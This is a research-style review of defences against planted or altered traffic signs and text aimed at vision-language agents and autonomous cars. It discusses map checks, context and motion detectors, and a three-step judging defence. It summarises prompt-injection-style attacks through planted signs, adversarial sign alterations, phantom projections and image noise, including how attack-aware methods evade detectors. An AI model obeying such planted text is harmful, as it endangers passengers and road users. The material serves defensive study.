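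A receiver can treat unsigned Galileo data as suspect because only one organisation has the right to send it, and that organisation signs it. A missing signature on a street sign is not grounds for suspicion as long as almost all genuine signs lack one. Burbano and colleagues doubt that this will change. They argue that authentication works where the trusted people form a closed, well-defined set, such as the members of a household who may give orders to a smart speaker. On a public street or in a disaster zone, an agent may have to take instructions from people nobody could have registered in advance. A passer-by who waves drivers away from a gas leak would not carry a digital credential, though a police officer directing traffic around a crash might conceivably have one.

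This argument is convincing for an agent that has to deal with everyone it meets, but authentication can still be useful. Road authorities could sign messages about planned closures long before anyone can authenticate a passer-by, and a car could then give more weight to a closure backed by a signed message. The research group at UC Santa Cruz also lists authentication of written instructions among its plans for future work. However, a signature on a printed sign would have a limit similar to that of Galileo's signed data, because it could show who made the sign but not whether the sign was still where the authority had put it.

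Burbano and colleagues also reject filtering text out of the image, because an agent still has to read genuine signs, such as those held by flaggers at roadworks, which automated vehicles already struggle with. They conclude that an agent has to decide whether an instruction is appropriate, given its physical state, environment and mission.

Appropriateness is a broader test than consistency because it compares a sign's command with both the environment and the mission. Comparing it with the environment is close to what navigation systems do, since it uses other evidence about the same place. Comparing it with the mission rules out the furniture advertisement, because turning right for a shop has nothing to do with taking a passenger to the airport. But a planted sign can fit the mission too. In the tracking experiments, the operator wanted the drone to find a police car, and the planted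 text labeled another car as a police car. Comparing the text with the mission would have made it look more credible. In one example, the evidence against the text was the car underneath it, a civilian sports car.

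## Comparing a sign with the stored map

A stored map is the simplest reference for checking a traffic sign because it may already include a record of the sign, and planting a false sign does not change that record. Many cars already combine maps and cameras to determine speed limits. This provides some evidence of how well the two agree on real roads, though nearly all of it concerns ordinary mistakes rather than attacks.

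### Finding the record of a sign

HD maps differ in what they record. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) describes the HD maps that companies have released for research. Waymo's map gives a speed limit for each lane, the position of each stop sign and the lanes that sign applies to. A map from the ride-hailing company Lyft includes traffic signs, traffic lights and lane restrictions. A map can therefore store a speed limit as a property of the lane without recording the sign that shows it. According to Highways News' *HERE launches Intelligent Speed Assistance map for carmakers*, one commercial map also includes limits that have no sign, such as a country's default limit for motorways.

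To find the record of a sign, a vehicle first has to work out where the sign is. It can add the sign's distance and direction to its own position and look for stored signs close to the result. The chi-squared score from the Kalman filter can measure how close is close enough:

d² = (s − m)ᵀ·S⁻¹·(s − m)

Here s is the measured position of the sign, m is the stored position and S is the expected variance of the difference. Suppose that, along the road, the car's own position has a typical error of 0.5 metres and its estimate of the distance to the sign has a typical error of 2 metres. Then S is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 square metres, and at the usual threshold of 3.841, any stored sign within about 4 metres of the measured position is a possible match.

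The vehicle then compares the type of sign, such as "stop" or "speed limit", and finally the value, such as 50. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled over a million images of signs in 454 categories. In a case study on real roads, they added each sign's category, its location and a generated text of its rule to a map. Records like these contain what a comparison needs, although the study built them without checking signs against them.

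The comparison can go wrong even when the camera reads a genuine sign correctly, because the sign may apply to other traffic. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists signs between a main road and its exit among the conditions that can impair the system. The consumer group Which? reports errors from signs on parallel roads.

The comparison has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Innocent explanation | Possible attack |
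|---|---|---|
| The sign matches its record | The sign is genuine and the map is current | A planted sign that repeats the real rule |
| The value differs | The limit has changed, or the camera misread it | Someone altered the sign |
| The map has no such sign | The sign is new or temporary, or the survey missed it | A planted sign |
| The vehicle does not see a mapped sign | Someone has removed it, or a lorry is in the way | Someone hid the sign or disguised it from the camera |

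A sign that matches the map may still be fake, but such a fake does little harm because the car would have followed the same rule anyway. Most planted signs, however, would be missing from the map.

### Speed assistance in the EU

Intelligent speed assistance shows the driver the current limit and either warns when the car exceeds it or holds the speed down. It has been compulsory in all new cars in the EU since July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers use cameras, map data or both.

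In good conditions, the system must determine the limit shown on a numerical sign no later than two seconds after the car passes it. In a test on real roads, it must have the right limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road (urban roads, other ordinary roads and motorways). Manufacturers must maintain this reliability for 14 years. If the system uses a map, they must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years.

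A map that is up to a year old will lack most temporary signs. The regulation therefore includes tests to ensure that systems recognise signs such as those at roadworks, either with a sensor or from live information that other vehicles share. A check for planted signs that rejected every sign missing from the map would also reject many of the temporary signs the system is supposed to obey. The requirements for determining the limit do not specify which source takes priority when camera and map disagree. If the system has no limit available and displays an assumed one, it must put a question mark next to the number.

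Schwarzer's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* reports that most cars combine a map with a camera, but that many of the maps are updated only every year and a half. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, gives extra points for updates at least every three months. Cameras also make mistakes, and Schwarzer mentions cars that mistook a symbol on the cover of a truck trailer for a speed limit. Kia warns of errors in the navigation data, on new roads and at roadworks.

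Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, tested three cars over about 4,500 miles of British roads in 2026. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) describes how the testers measured accuracy in two ways: over the distance driven, as the EU does, and at each change of limit. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for each car:

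| Car | Correct over distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars met the 90% standard, but the MG showed the wrong limit at about one in four speed limit changes. The standard measures distance, so a single correctly read motorway sign can add many miles to a car's score. The error rate at changes is a better guide to how a car would handle a new or false sign, because both signal a change in the limit. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham considers the three systems representative of 10% of those in new cars.

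The published results do not separate the cases in which camera and map disagreed, so they do not show which source each car followed. But Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, which suggests that the car relied a good deal on its map.

All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham recommends filtering out any value that is not a legal limit in the country. This is a crude map check that uses one short list of limits for the whole country. It would reject 100 mph but accept a false 30 on a 60 mph road. Awan notes that a wrong limit can cause harsh braking or acceleration if the system is linked to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed automatically.

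### Robotaxis and closed roads

Waymo (2020) describes how its robotaxis compare live sensor data with the stored map. When a car detects that the road has changed, it can choose another route and share the change with the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. In some cases, Waymo's mapping team checks the change first. The company writes that its cars can also recognise and adjust to closures and construction zones that are missing from the map. Zoox, another robotaxi company, employs cartographers to respond to "world change" events.

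Both companies treat a mismatch as evidence that the road has changed, which is sensible when nearly every mismatch has an innocent cause. Neither company explains in these publications what a car does when a single sign contradicts the map and nothing else about the road has changed, which is the case that matters most for planted signs.

A recent Waymo recall shows the danger of the opposite mistake, driving past a genuine sign. On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a motorway ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers 3,871 vehicles. It attributes the problem to cars that did not recognise a construction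 zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

The report does not list the map as a cause, so this is not a known case of a car trusting its map over a sign. But a check that made cars ignore unmapped signs would cause this kind of failure more often. Because the Phoenix closures were planned, a record of them could have existed before the cars arrived. Waymo's remedy includes operational changes to better identify planned construction zones, as well as software that slows the car when it detects that it may be in one.

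### Altered and hidden signs

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee showed that a slightly altered 35 mph sign could make the camera system in older Teslas read 85. In their demonstration, the car began to accelerate towards the false limit. Comparing the reading with a current map of that road would have revealed the conflict.

Later research suggests that results like this do not carry over easily from one car to another. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from popular US brands. They reproduced three published attacks meant to stop a camera from recognising a real sign, and tried them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two worked in every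 run, both on the stop sign in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

One likely reason is that cars store signs in memory. Wang and colleagues displayed a sign to each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there and cleared it from memory only after passing it. Software that tracks objects from one camera frame to the next typically discards them within three seconds.

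This memory has opposite effects on hiding a real sign and on showing a false one. Suppose that a car has n separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed every time. To make the car register a false sign, it only has to succeed once:

hiding a real sign: pⁿ

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

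With five chances and p = 0.5, the probability of success is 3% for hiding a sign and 97% for showing a false one. Wang and colleagues found a smaller but still large difference when they applied this reasoning to an earlier study's attacks on sign-recognition software. When the attacker did not know which model the software used, the calculated success rates were 12% for hiding and 64% for showing a false sign. These rates are based on tests of research software, not of the four cars.

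The memory that helps a driver when a lorry blocks a genuine sign could therefore also preserve a brief misreading. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars, but all four cars recognised the unaltered signs in every control run. No map could have contained these signs, because the researchers had put them up temporarily on the roof of a car park. For 12 of the 13 brands that offered sign recognition, including all those tested, the researchers found no mention in the manuals or official websites of any source other than the camera. They left the possible effect of maps to later research.

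### Why most mismatches are innocent

The main objection to using a map as a check on signs is that roads change. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that one sign in 1,000 differs from the map because the road has changed, that one in 1,000,000 is planted, and that an alarm detects every mismatch without error. Among a million signs, the alarm will sound 1,000 times for changed roads and once for a planted sign:

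share of alarms that are right = 1 / (1,000 + 1) = 1 / 1,001

The alarm goes off for only 0.1% of genuine signs, but about 99.9% of alarms are false because planted signs are much rarer than roadworks. Better cameras would not help, since the alarm already compares signs with the map without error. If faster updates cut the number of out-of-date map records to a tenth, one alarm in 101 would be correct.

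A mismatch still raises the probability that a sign is planted almost a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in 1,001. If a second source, such as signed messages about roadworks, could confirm 99% of the genuine changes and none of the planted signs, ten innocent mismatches would remain for each planted sign, so one in 11 of the remaining mismatches would be a planted sign. That might justify asking a remote operator to look at the sign, but not automatically ignoring the sign.

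Lambert and Hays measured how often maps go out of date, using five months of data from a fleet of automated vehicles. They divided the maps of six American cities into squares of 30 by 30 metres and counted permanent changes to lanes and pedestrian crossings. In Pittsburgh, about seven squares in 1,000 changed during the five months, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 in Austin and Palo Alto. A vehicle had about a one in 18,000 chance of meeting a changed square at any given time. The figures cover only ordinary city streets that the fleet visited regularly, and they exclude temporary changes such as roadworks. Temporary changes are far more common in cities, so the rate for temporary signs is probably much higher.

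Lambert and Hays also tested how well software can detect that a map is out of date. Their dataset contains 1,043 recordings of about 54 seconds each, more than 200 of them with real changes. Because real changes are rare, they trained their models on accurate maps that they had altered, for example by deleting a crossing or adding a cycle lane. They then tested the models on real changes.

In the main comparison, the best model had a mean accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. It recognised 67% of the changed scenes and 78% of the unchanged ones. A variation in training raised the mean to 73.4%. The models were 10–20 percentage points less accurate on the real test than in validation, so a study that used only artificial changes would have overstated their accuracy. Lambert and Hays concluded that the models were not yet accurate enough to use in a vehicle.

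If the model wrongly flagged 22% of unchanged squares and only one square in 18,000 had changed, about one alarm in 6,000 would point to a real change, and even fewer would point to an attack.

Individual signs should be easier to compare than lane markings, because each has a definite position and type. *Trust, but Verify* does not test this, but *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (2021) does, by comparing signs in dashcam video with stored records. On one route, the software correctly reported four signs as removed and six as still in place, but missed a roadworks sign. On another route, where nothing had changed, it classified 16 of 20 signs correctly, and some of the apparent changes were signs that the stored records had wrongly left out. Overall accuracy was 85%, on a sample of a few dozen signs.

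### Commands a map can test

Speed limits suit a map check best because the map stores a number. They are also a partial exception to the rule that commands have no error model. Limits change in steps, and a change from 35 to 85 mph must be much rarer than one from 35 to 25. An engineer could count real changes of each size and treat the rarest as the most suspicious. The harm from a wrong decision also depends on the direction of the change, since a car loses nothing by ignoring a false 85 but may injure someone by ignoring a genuine 25 outside a school.

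A map can only partly verify a sign that tells a car to turn left. It shows whether there is a road on the left, whether that road is one-way and whether the turn is legal. An agent could therefore use the map to detect a sign that directs the car the wrong way down a one-way street, but not one that directs it into an ordinary side street.

Closures are harder still, because almost every genuine closure conflicts with the stored map until someone updates it. Sharing changes across a fleet, as Waymo does, shortens this delay, but the first car to reach a new closure still has no record of it.

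An agent cannot use a map to check commands that depend on the present moment, such as one on a road worker's hand-held sign, or on a particular object, such as one on a car's label. Driving is therefore the only one of the three tasks in the CHAI experiments where a road map could have contradicted many of the planted signs. Burbano and colleagues did not test this comparison, so their results do not show how many planted signs a map would have exposed.

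## Comparing a sign with its surroundings and the traffic

A stored map has no record of a sign that someone put up this morning, but a camera can show the sign's current surroundings, including whether it hangs on a post, whether there is a junction nearby and what other vehicles are doing. Researchers have built checks that use several of these cues, mainly to detect projected images and altered objects that cause errors in a car's recognition software. A planted sign is usually a real object with real words on it, so a check that works well on projections may not work on the sign.

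### Light, surface and depth

A camera is the only sensor that can read a traffic sign, as Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, point out. They therefore compare two interpretations of the same image. An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it, while a segmentation model traces the object's outline and labels it too. Two results match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score C combines the share of the detector's objects that have a match, C(det), with the same share for the segmentation model, C(seg):

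C = 2·C(det)·C(seg) / (C(det) + C(seg))

Suppose the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight, and seven match. Then C(det) is 0.7, C(seg) is 0.875 and C is 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 30 objects and only two match, C drops to 0.11. The system raises an alarm when C is below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street images from the driving dataset BDD100K and on altered copies. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen altered image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, while every pair scored above 85% and the best reached 99.9%. The AUC covers all possible thresholds, so it does not show how many false alarms a car would have at any one of them. The method also detected a physical attack on a traffic sign.

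Unlike navigation sources, the two models did not have to be independent. When they had similar designs, an attack on one usually misled the other too, but in a different way, so the score still fell, in some cases to about zero. However, each attack in the main test targeted only one of the two models. A legible planted sign would probably cause no disagreement, because both models would be right to report a sign.

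GhostBusters, a detector from 2020, checks signs more directly. Its developers had shown that driver-assistance systems react to "phantoms", which are projected or displayed images of objects. On closed roads, a Tesla Model X slowed for a projected pedestrian, even though the image had no depth and the car had radar and ultrasonic sensors. The car also stopped for a stop sign shown in an advertisement on a screen.

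GhostBusters uses four small neural networks, each checking one aspect of a sign. The context network checks whether a sign belongs in its surroundings, using an image with the sign itself blanked out. The surface network detects textures that a real sign would not have, such as bricks or leaves, and the light network detects unusual brightness. The depth network uses how the image shifts between frames as the car moves. A fifth network combines the results.

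The developers recorded genuine signs on city streets at night and phantoms on nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms, compared with 97.6% for a single network. It was also harder to deceive than any of its four networks alone when the developers attacked it with full knowledge of its design. But they had tuned the threshold to give no false alarms. Even if every test image had shown a genuine sign, a detector that wrongly flags one genuine sign in 1,700 would have about a one in 20 chance of raising no false alarms, and a car passes far more than 1,700 signs in its lifetime.

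A printed sign reflects light normally, has an ordinary surface and is as flat as any other sign, so of the four networks, only the one for context would have much evidence that it is false. *bAdvertisement* (2022) examines false signs in printed advertisements and reports that commercial driver-assistance systems classified signs without using their colour or surroundings, so they ignored the context that could have exposed the false ones.

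Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, checks depth more directly and would show that a projected pedestrian is only a patch of flat road. But not every car has it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, lists four lidar units on Waymo's sixth-generation system, eight to twelve on Zoox's robotaxi and none on Tesla's cars. The survey also warns that some systems merge camera and lidar data before checking either separately, which lets an error in one spread to the combined result. Systems that merge only the finished results are easier to cross-check, but may gain less from using the sensors together. In either case, lidar would only confirm that a printed sign is physically there.

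### What normally appears near a sign

Another way to check a sign is to ask whether it belongs with the things around it. Mishra, Stricker and Rambach (2026), in *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, use the example of a runner, who is normal on a track but not on a highway. Many detectors reduce the whole image x to a single list of numbers φ(x) and apply a decision rule ψ to it. If two images x and x′ produce the same list, the detector has to give the same answer for both:

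φ(x) = φ(x′) implies ψ(φ(x)) = ψ(φ(x′))

If x shows the runner on a track and x′ shows the same runner on a highway, one of the answers must be wrong. The proof applies only when the lists are identical. In practice they are more often only similar, which makes the two cases hard but not impossible to tell apart.

Mishra and colleagues built a model that represents the subject, its surroundings and the whole scene separately. They trained it on 23,000 synthetic images and tested it on 1,026 real ones, 479 of which had something out of place. Its AUC was 80.2%, compared with 73.1% for a small general-purpose vision-language model and 41% to 62% for the other methods. The study gives no false-alarm rate, but an AUC of 80% means that the model rates an ordinary image as more suspicious than an abnormal one about one time in five, which is much too often for a car.

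Training data for this task are scarce because real scenes with misplaced objects are rare. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) creates such scenes by replacing one object in each photo with a generated one, which may or may not suit the scene.

In driving, *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) defines a "semantic anomaly" as a scene with familiar objects in an unexpected arrangement, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. This is closer to planted signs, because the traffic lights are real and a camera identifies them correctly. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) tested a simulated car that obeyed every stop sign and traffic light it detected. Stop signs on billboards and traffic lights on trucks made it stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. Recognising these cases takes some judgement. *Vision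 Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that GPT-4o described a stop sign on a billboard as normal and as a useful safety reminder.

The most detailed results for road signs are older. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, start from the observation that stop signs usually appear near stop lines, crossings and street names. Their system describes each object by its appearance and by its relation to other objects, the background and the scene as a whole. For each class of object c, such as "stop sign", they train an autoencoder A, a neural network that compresses a description x and then tries to restore it. The system raises an alarm when the restored version differs too much from the original:

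error = L(x, A(x)) > threshold

L measures the difference between a description and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Each autoencoder reconstructs descriptions of its own class well and others badly. If an attack makes the car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the system uses the autoencoder for speed limit signs. A stop line and a crossing are not typical of the descriptions that autoencoder was trained on, so the error is large.

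Li and colleagues tested the system on two large collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, and obtained AUCs of 87–99% against six kinds of attack. They then took 1,000 stop signs from COCO, altered so that the recognition software misread them, and measured how many the system detected at fixed false-alarm rates. For comparison, they ran a version without the explicit relations between objects.

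| False-alarm rate | Detected by the full system | Detected without the relations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 52% |
| 1% | 74% | 64% |
| 5% | 89% | 83% |
| 10% | 93% | 91% |

The relations help most when false alarms have to be rare, as they do in a car. But these rates are per image region, not per image or per drive. If a car checked 20 regions in each of ten frames a second, a rate of 0.1% would produce a false alarm about every five seconds. The system tends to do better in busy scenes, because each additional object provides more context. On an empty country road, it would have little to compare a sign with.

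COCO has a category for stop signs but none for other road signs, so these results don't show how the system would handle "road closed" boards or roadworks signs. Temporary signs are hard for any check of this kind because a crew may place a genuine board in the middle of a lane, where a sign would normally be out of place. Someone who plants a stop sign can also choose a junction where it fits in. None of these studies measures how often cones or road workers accompany genuine roadworks signs.

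### Whether an object moves as its label implies

*AD²* (2026) describes a classifier for cars in which a single network turns camera images into driving decisions. The classifier looks for disagreements between cameras with overlapping views and between successive frames, because interference with the images often causes one or the other. A planted sign would normally pass both tests because it appears as the same sign in each camera and each frame.

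Other checks compare an object's movement with its label. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector called PercepGuard. A car's tracking software draws a box around each object in every frame. PercepGuard uses only the sequence of boxes, without the image inside them, to classify the object as a car, a pedestrian or something else. It raises an alarm if its classification differs from the recognition software's label. It can produce a result after five frames.

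Man and colleagues trained and tested PercepGuard on about 5,000 bicycles, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks from BDD100K. It raised false alarms on 5% of genuine objects. It detected more than 99% of attacks that made the software label a car as a person, provided the attacker did not know about the check. The rate fell to about 86% in the worst case when the attacker knew about it, because the attacker could also change the shape of the bounding boxes.

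Adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed raised detection to 99% in simulation, where the false-alarm rate was 8%. A pedestrian cannot keep pace with a car on a motorway, so changing the shape of the box was no longer enough to avoid detection. Detection dropped to 85% if the attacker falsified the speed sensor as well as the camera image, and to 73% if the attacker also falsified the lidar. In tests on real roads with unaltered speed readings, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

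Later results from other teams were less favourable to PercepGuard. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, retested it on their own data and measured 95.9% detection but 23.3% false alarms. They found that the attacks often worked in some frames and not others, so an object appeared to jump and PercepGuard classified it as something faster. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of drones that follow a target, an attack that took the check into account reduced its detection rate to 2.8%.

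PhySense, Yu and colleagues' system, combines an object's movement with its size, surface texture and interactions with other road users. Repainting a car to resemble a pedestrian doesn't change its size or the distance the driver behind keeps from it. Yu and colleagues tested the system on tens of thousands of short recordings from two public driving datasets and a simulator. It detected more than 99% of misclassified objects, with false alarm rates between zero and 5.2%. It also suggested the correct label about 98% of the time. That figure fell to 70% without size and to 89% without interactions, so the system depended more on size. Like PercepGuard, it covered bicycles, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks in these tests, but not signs.

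In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues apply a similar check to an object's parts, reconstructing them and testing whether they fit the object's label. For lidar, *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses objects' earlier motion to predict where they should be. For counterfeit cars, it reports a detection success rate of 98% and a recall (the share of counterfeits found) of 91%.

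Motion provides less information about signs because most of them stand still. A moving sign may be on a lorry or a bus, but road crews also mount genuine signs on vehicles. A sign's message can be more informative. In one case in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a language model recognised an inconsistency when a car identified a stop sign for three frames and then a speed limit sign in the same place. This check would catch software that misreads a sign halfway through the approach, but not a planted sign that reads the same throughout. It could also flag a road worker's genuine hand-held sign, which may change during the approach.

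### Traffic as evidence

The checks above mostly test whether an object is what it appears to be. A planted sign usually passes them, but that doesn't establish whether the car should follow it. The behavior of other vehicles may help because their drivers have to follow genuine signs too.

Researchers have used traffic in this way to detect hidden hazards. *People as Sensors* (2017) uses other drivers' actions to infer that a pedestrian is present where the car's view is blocked. For example, a driver who brakes for no visible reason may have seen someone. *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (2019) treats all human road users as distributed sensors, each with a different view of the scene. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) extends the idea to several drivers at once. In its example, a car waiting to turn left blocks the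 view of the oncoming lane. Its waiting suggests that something is coming, so a car that wants to turn right should wait too.

These studies infer physical hazards, not traffic rules, and none compares traffic with a sign. PhySense comes closest. Yu and colleagues mention vehicles slowing at stop signs as behaviour that could help to identify objects, but their interaction rules cover only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, not signs. No published study appears to have used traffic to test a suspect sign.

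An invented example shows how much such evidence could be worth. Suppose that 90% of drivers slow down at a genuine stop sign. If the sign is planted and people can tell, only 5% slow down at that spot, for other reasons. A driver who does not slow down is then 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 times as likely at a planted sign as at a genuine one. In the earlier map example there was one planted sign for every 1,000 innocent mismatches. After n drivers have passed an unmapped stop sign without slowing, the odds that it is planted are

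(1 / 1,000) × 9.5ⁿ

One such driver raises the odds to about 1 in 105, and three raise them to nearly even. Three drivers would therefore be far stronger evidence than the mismatch with the map, but the calculation assumes that each driver decides independently. Drivers often follow the vehicle ahead, in which case the second and third add little evidence beyond the first.

The calculation also leaves out a common cause, since the other drivers can read the sign too. If a planted "road closed" sign convinces people, they turn round just as they would at a genuine one. The two probabilities are then equal, so traffic provides no evidence either way. A car that counted each driver who turned back as independent support would become more confident in the false sign.

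Traffic is therefore most useful against signs that mislead a model but not a person. Most human drivers would ignore the furniture shop's "turn right", and a car could treat the fact that nobody else turned as evidence against obeying the sign. It would learn much less from other automated vehicles that run the same model, because they are likely to make the same mistake. For example, a car behind one of the Waymo cars that drove into construction zones could have wrongly concluded that the lane was open.

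The value of the evidence also depends on the command:

| Sign | Traffic that would support it | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Vehicles stop at the line | Drivers also stop for queues and pedestrians |
| Speed limit | Vehicles slow to the limit | Many drivers exceed genuine limits |
| Road closed | No vehicles beyond the sign | Quiet streets are empty too |
| Turn left | Vehicles turn left | Drivers may be going that way already |

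Even without an attacker, a driver's behaviour can be the same in opposite road conditions. The 2021 study notes that a driver may travel at the speed limit both in traffic and on an empty road, so steady speed does not show whether the space ahead is clear.

The car may also have no time to wait for evidence from traffic. At 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres a second, and it may reach a stop sign before another vehicle does. Late at night there may be no other vehicles, and a drone deciding whether to land on a rooftop has no traffic to watch.

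## Letting a model judge whether a sign should be followed

Maps and traffic can show whether a sign fits the facts, but an agent also has to decide whether the sign applies to it. The furniture shop's "turn right" is accurate but gives a car no reason to turn. Deciding this takes some understanding of language and the task, so several research groups have tried having a model decide.

In the most direct attempt, *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues tested seven models on text that an agent should follow and text that it should ignore. They then built a defence that separates reading a sign from deciding whether to follow it.

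### Text to heed and text to ignore

Programmers draw a trust boundary between input that a program may act on, such as its owner's commands, and outside data that it should only process. On a street this boundary breaks down, because a genuine warning and a planted sign both reach the agent as pixels, with nothing to show who wrote them. Chang and colleagues call this trust boundary confusion. In their example, a "turn right" sign is helpful if it leads a car around a roadblock, irrelevant if it belongs to a car park, and dangerous if someone put it up to send the car over a cliff.

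An agent can err by following its user's instruction despite a genuine warning, which Chang and colleagues call failing closed, or by obeying misleading text, which they call failing open. Earlier studies such as CHAI measured only how often agents obeyed false text, so an agent that ignored every sign would have scored perfectly.

To measure both errors, Chang and colleagues built a "dual-intent" dataset that combines each image and user instruction with both kinds of text. The part for photo-editing agents has 50 images and 2,500 combinations of instruction and text, of which they used 250 in the main tests. For example, a user might ask for pink hair while text in the photo either states that the photo is under copyright or asks for a different edit. The part for household robots has 25 scenes and 400 combinations, of which they tested 100. A user might ask the robot to put a credit card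 on a shelf while a note in the scene either warns of wet paint or tells the robot to throw the card away.

They counted a text as followed if the agent's plan was closer to what the text called for than to what the user wanted, so a plan could count even if it only partly complied with the text. They compared the plans by their sequence of steps, content and meaning.

### Reading without acting

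Most of the models could read the text reliably, but they did not always use it. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of misleading texts the agent followed, then the percentage of helpful ones. An ideal agent would score 0 / 100.

| Model | No defence | Text listed, but not judged | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 / 65.0% | 2.4 / 70.7% | 0.7 / 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 / 3.7% | 3.5 / 21.3% | 0.0 / 97.0% |
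| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 / 45.3% | 36.0 / 52.0% | 0.7 / 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 / 9.3% | 29.1 / 28.3% | 3.3 / 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 / 2.0% | 5.8 / 1.7% | 0.7 / 90.0% |
| InternVL3 | 3.0 / 5.0% | 6.0 / 0.1% | 2.3 / 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0 / 3.0% | 4.0 / 1.7% | 0.0 / 38.0% |

Without a defence, five of the seven models ignored more than 90% of the helpful text. Chang and colleagues call this "modality laziness", because the models relied on the typed instruction and neglected the image. Such a model would be hard to mislead with a planted sign, but it might also drive past a genuine road closure sign.

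Chang and colleagues write that misleading text influenced most models more than helpful text did. In these results, helpful text had more influence than misleading text on every model except Claude. The household tasks may explain the difference, since they found the agents most vulnerable there.

The misleading text also succeeded far less often than the signs in CHAI, where attack success rates were mostly between 50% and 90%. The CHAI agents had to answer a question about the scene, whereas here the text had to override an explicit command from the user. The text was also plain, and nobody had refined it to be persuasive. More elaborate wording raised the success rate against GPT-4o in photo editing from about 8% to 29%.

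### Listing, judging and planning

The defence replaces a single call to the model with three:

1. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the image, without deciding which of them matter.
2. The second call receives this list, the user's instruction and the safety norms for the setting, such as rules about copyright or physical hazards. It classifies the text as helpful or misleading.
3. The third call plans the action. If the text is helpful, the planner works from the text and no longer sees the user's instruction. If the text is misleading, the planner has orders to disregard it and do what the user asked.

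Chang and colleagues compared this with simpler defences on a GPT-4o photo-editing agent, with the text worded seven ways. The ranges show the lowest and highest results across the seven wordings.

| Defence | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5–29% | 17–65% |
| Ordinary text-recognition software lists the text | 1–5% | 24–36% |
| The model lists the text | 2–14% | 65–78% |
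| A filter blocks all embedded instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Three calls | 1–5% | 81–100% |

The filter blocked every instruction, helpful or misleading, so on a road it would make an agent ignore every stop sign. The three calls blocked nearly as much misleading text and kept most of the helpful text. Across all seven models and both kinds of task, misleading text succeeded in 2.5% of cases on average. DeepSeek still did poorly on helpful text and always ignored one of the two copyright-style warnings.

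Most models needed both the list and the judgement. When Chang and colleagues left out the first call, Gemini and Claude followed almost no helpful text, although GPT-4o still followed 97% of it.

These results are good, but the data may make judging easier than it would be on a street. In the published examples, the helpful text always forbids something or warns of a hazard, while the misleading text always asks for a different action. A judge could therefore score well by accepting prohibitions and rejecting commands, but it would then reject a genuine "turn right" at a detour and accept a planted "road closed". Chang and colleagues mention both helpful and misleading versions of "turn right", but measured success rates only for photo editing and household tasks.

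### Image noise and delay

The defence worked much less well against image noise, meaning small pixel changes that someone with full access to the model calculates to steer its answer. Without a defence, noise steered a Qwen-based photo-editing agent towards the misleading goal in 85–94% of cases. With the three calls, it still succeeded in 34–56%. The second call judged only 55–66% of these cases correctly, probably because noise has no readable words for the first call to list.

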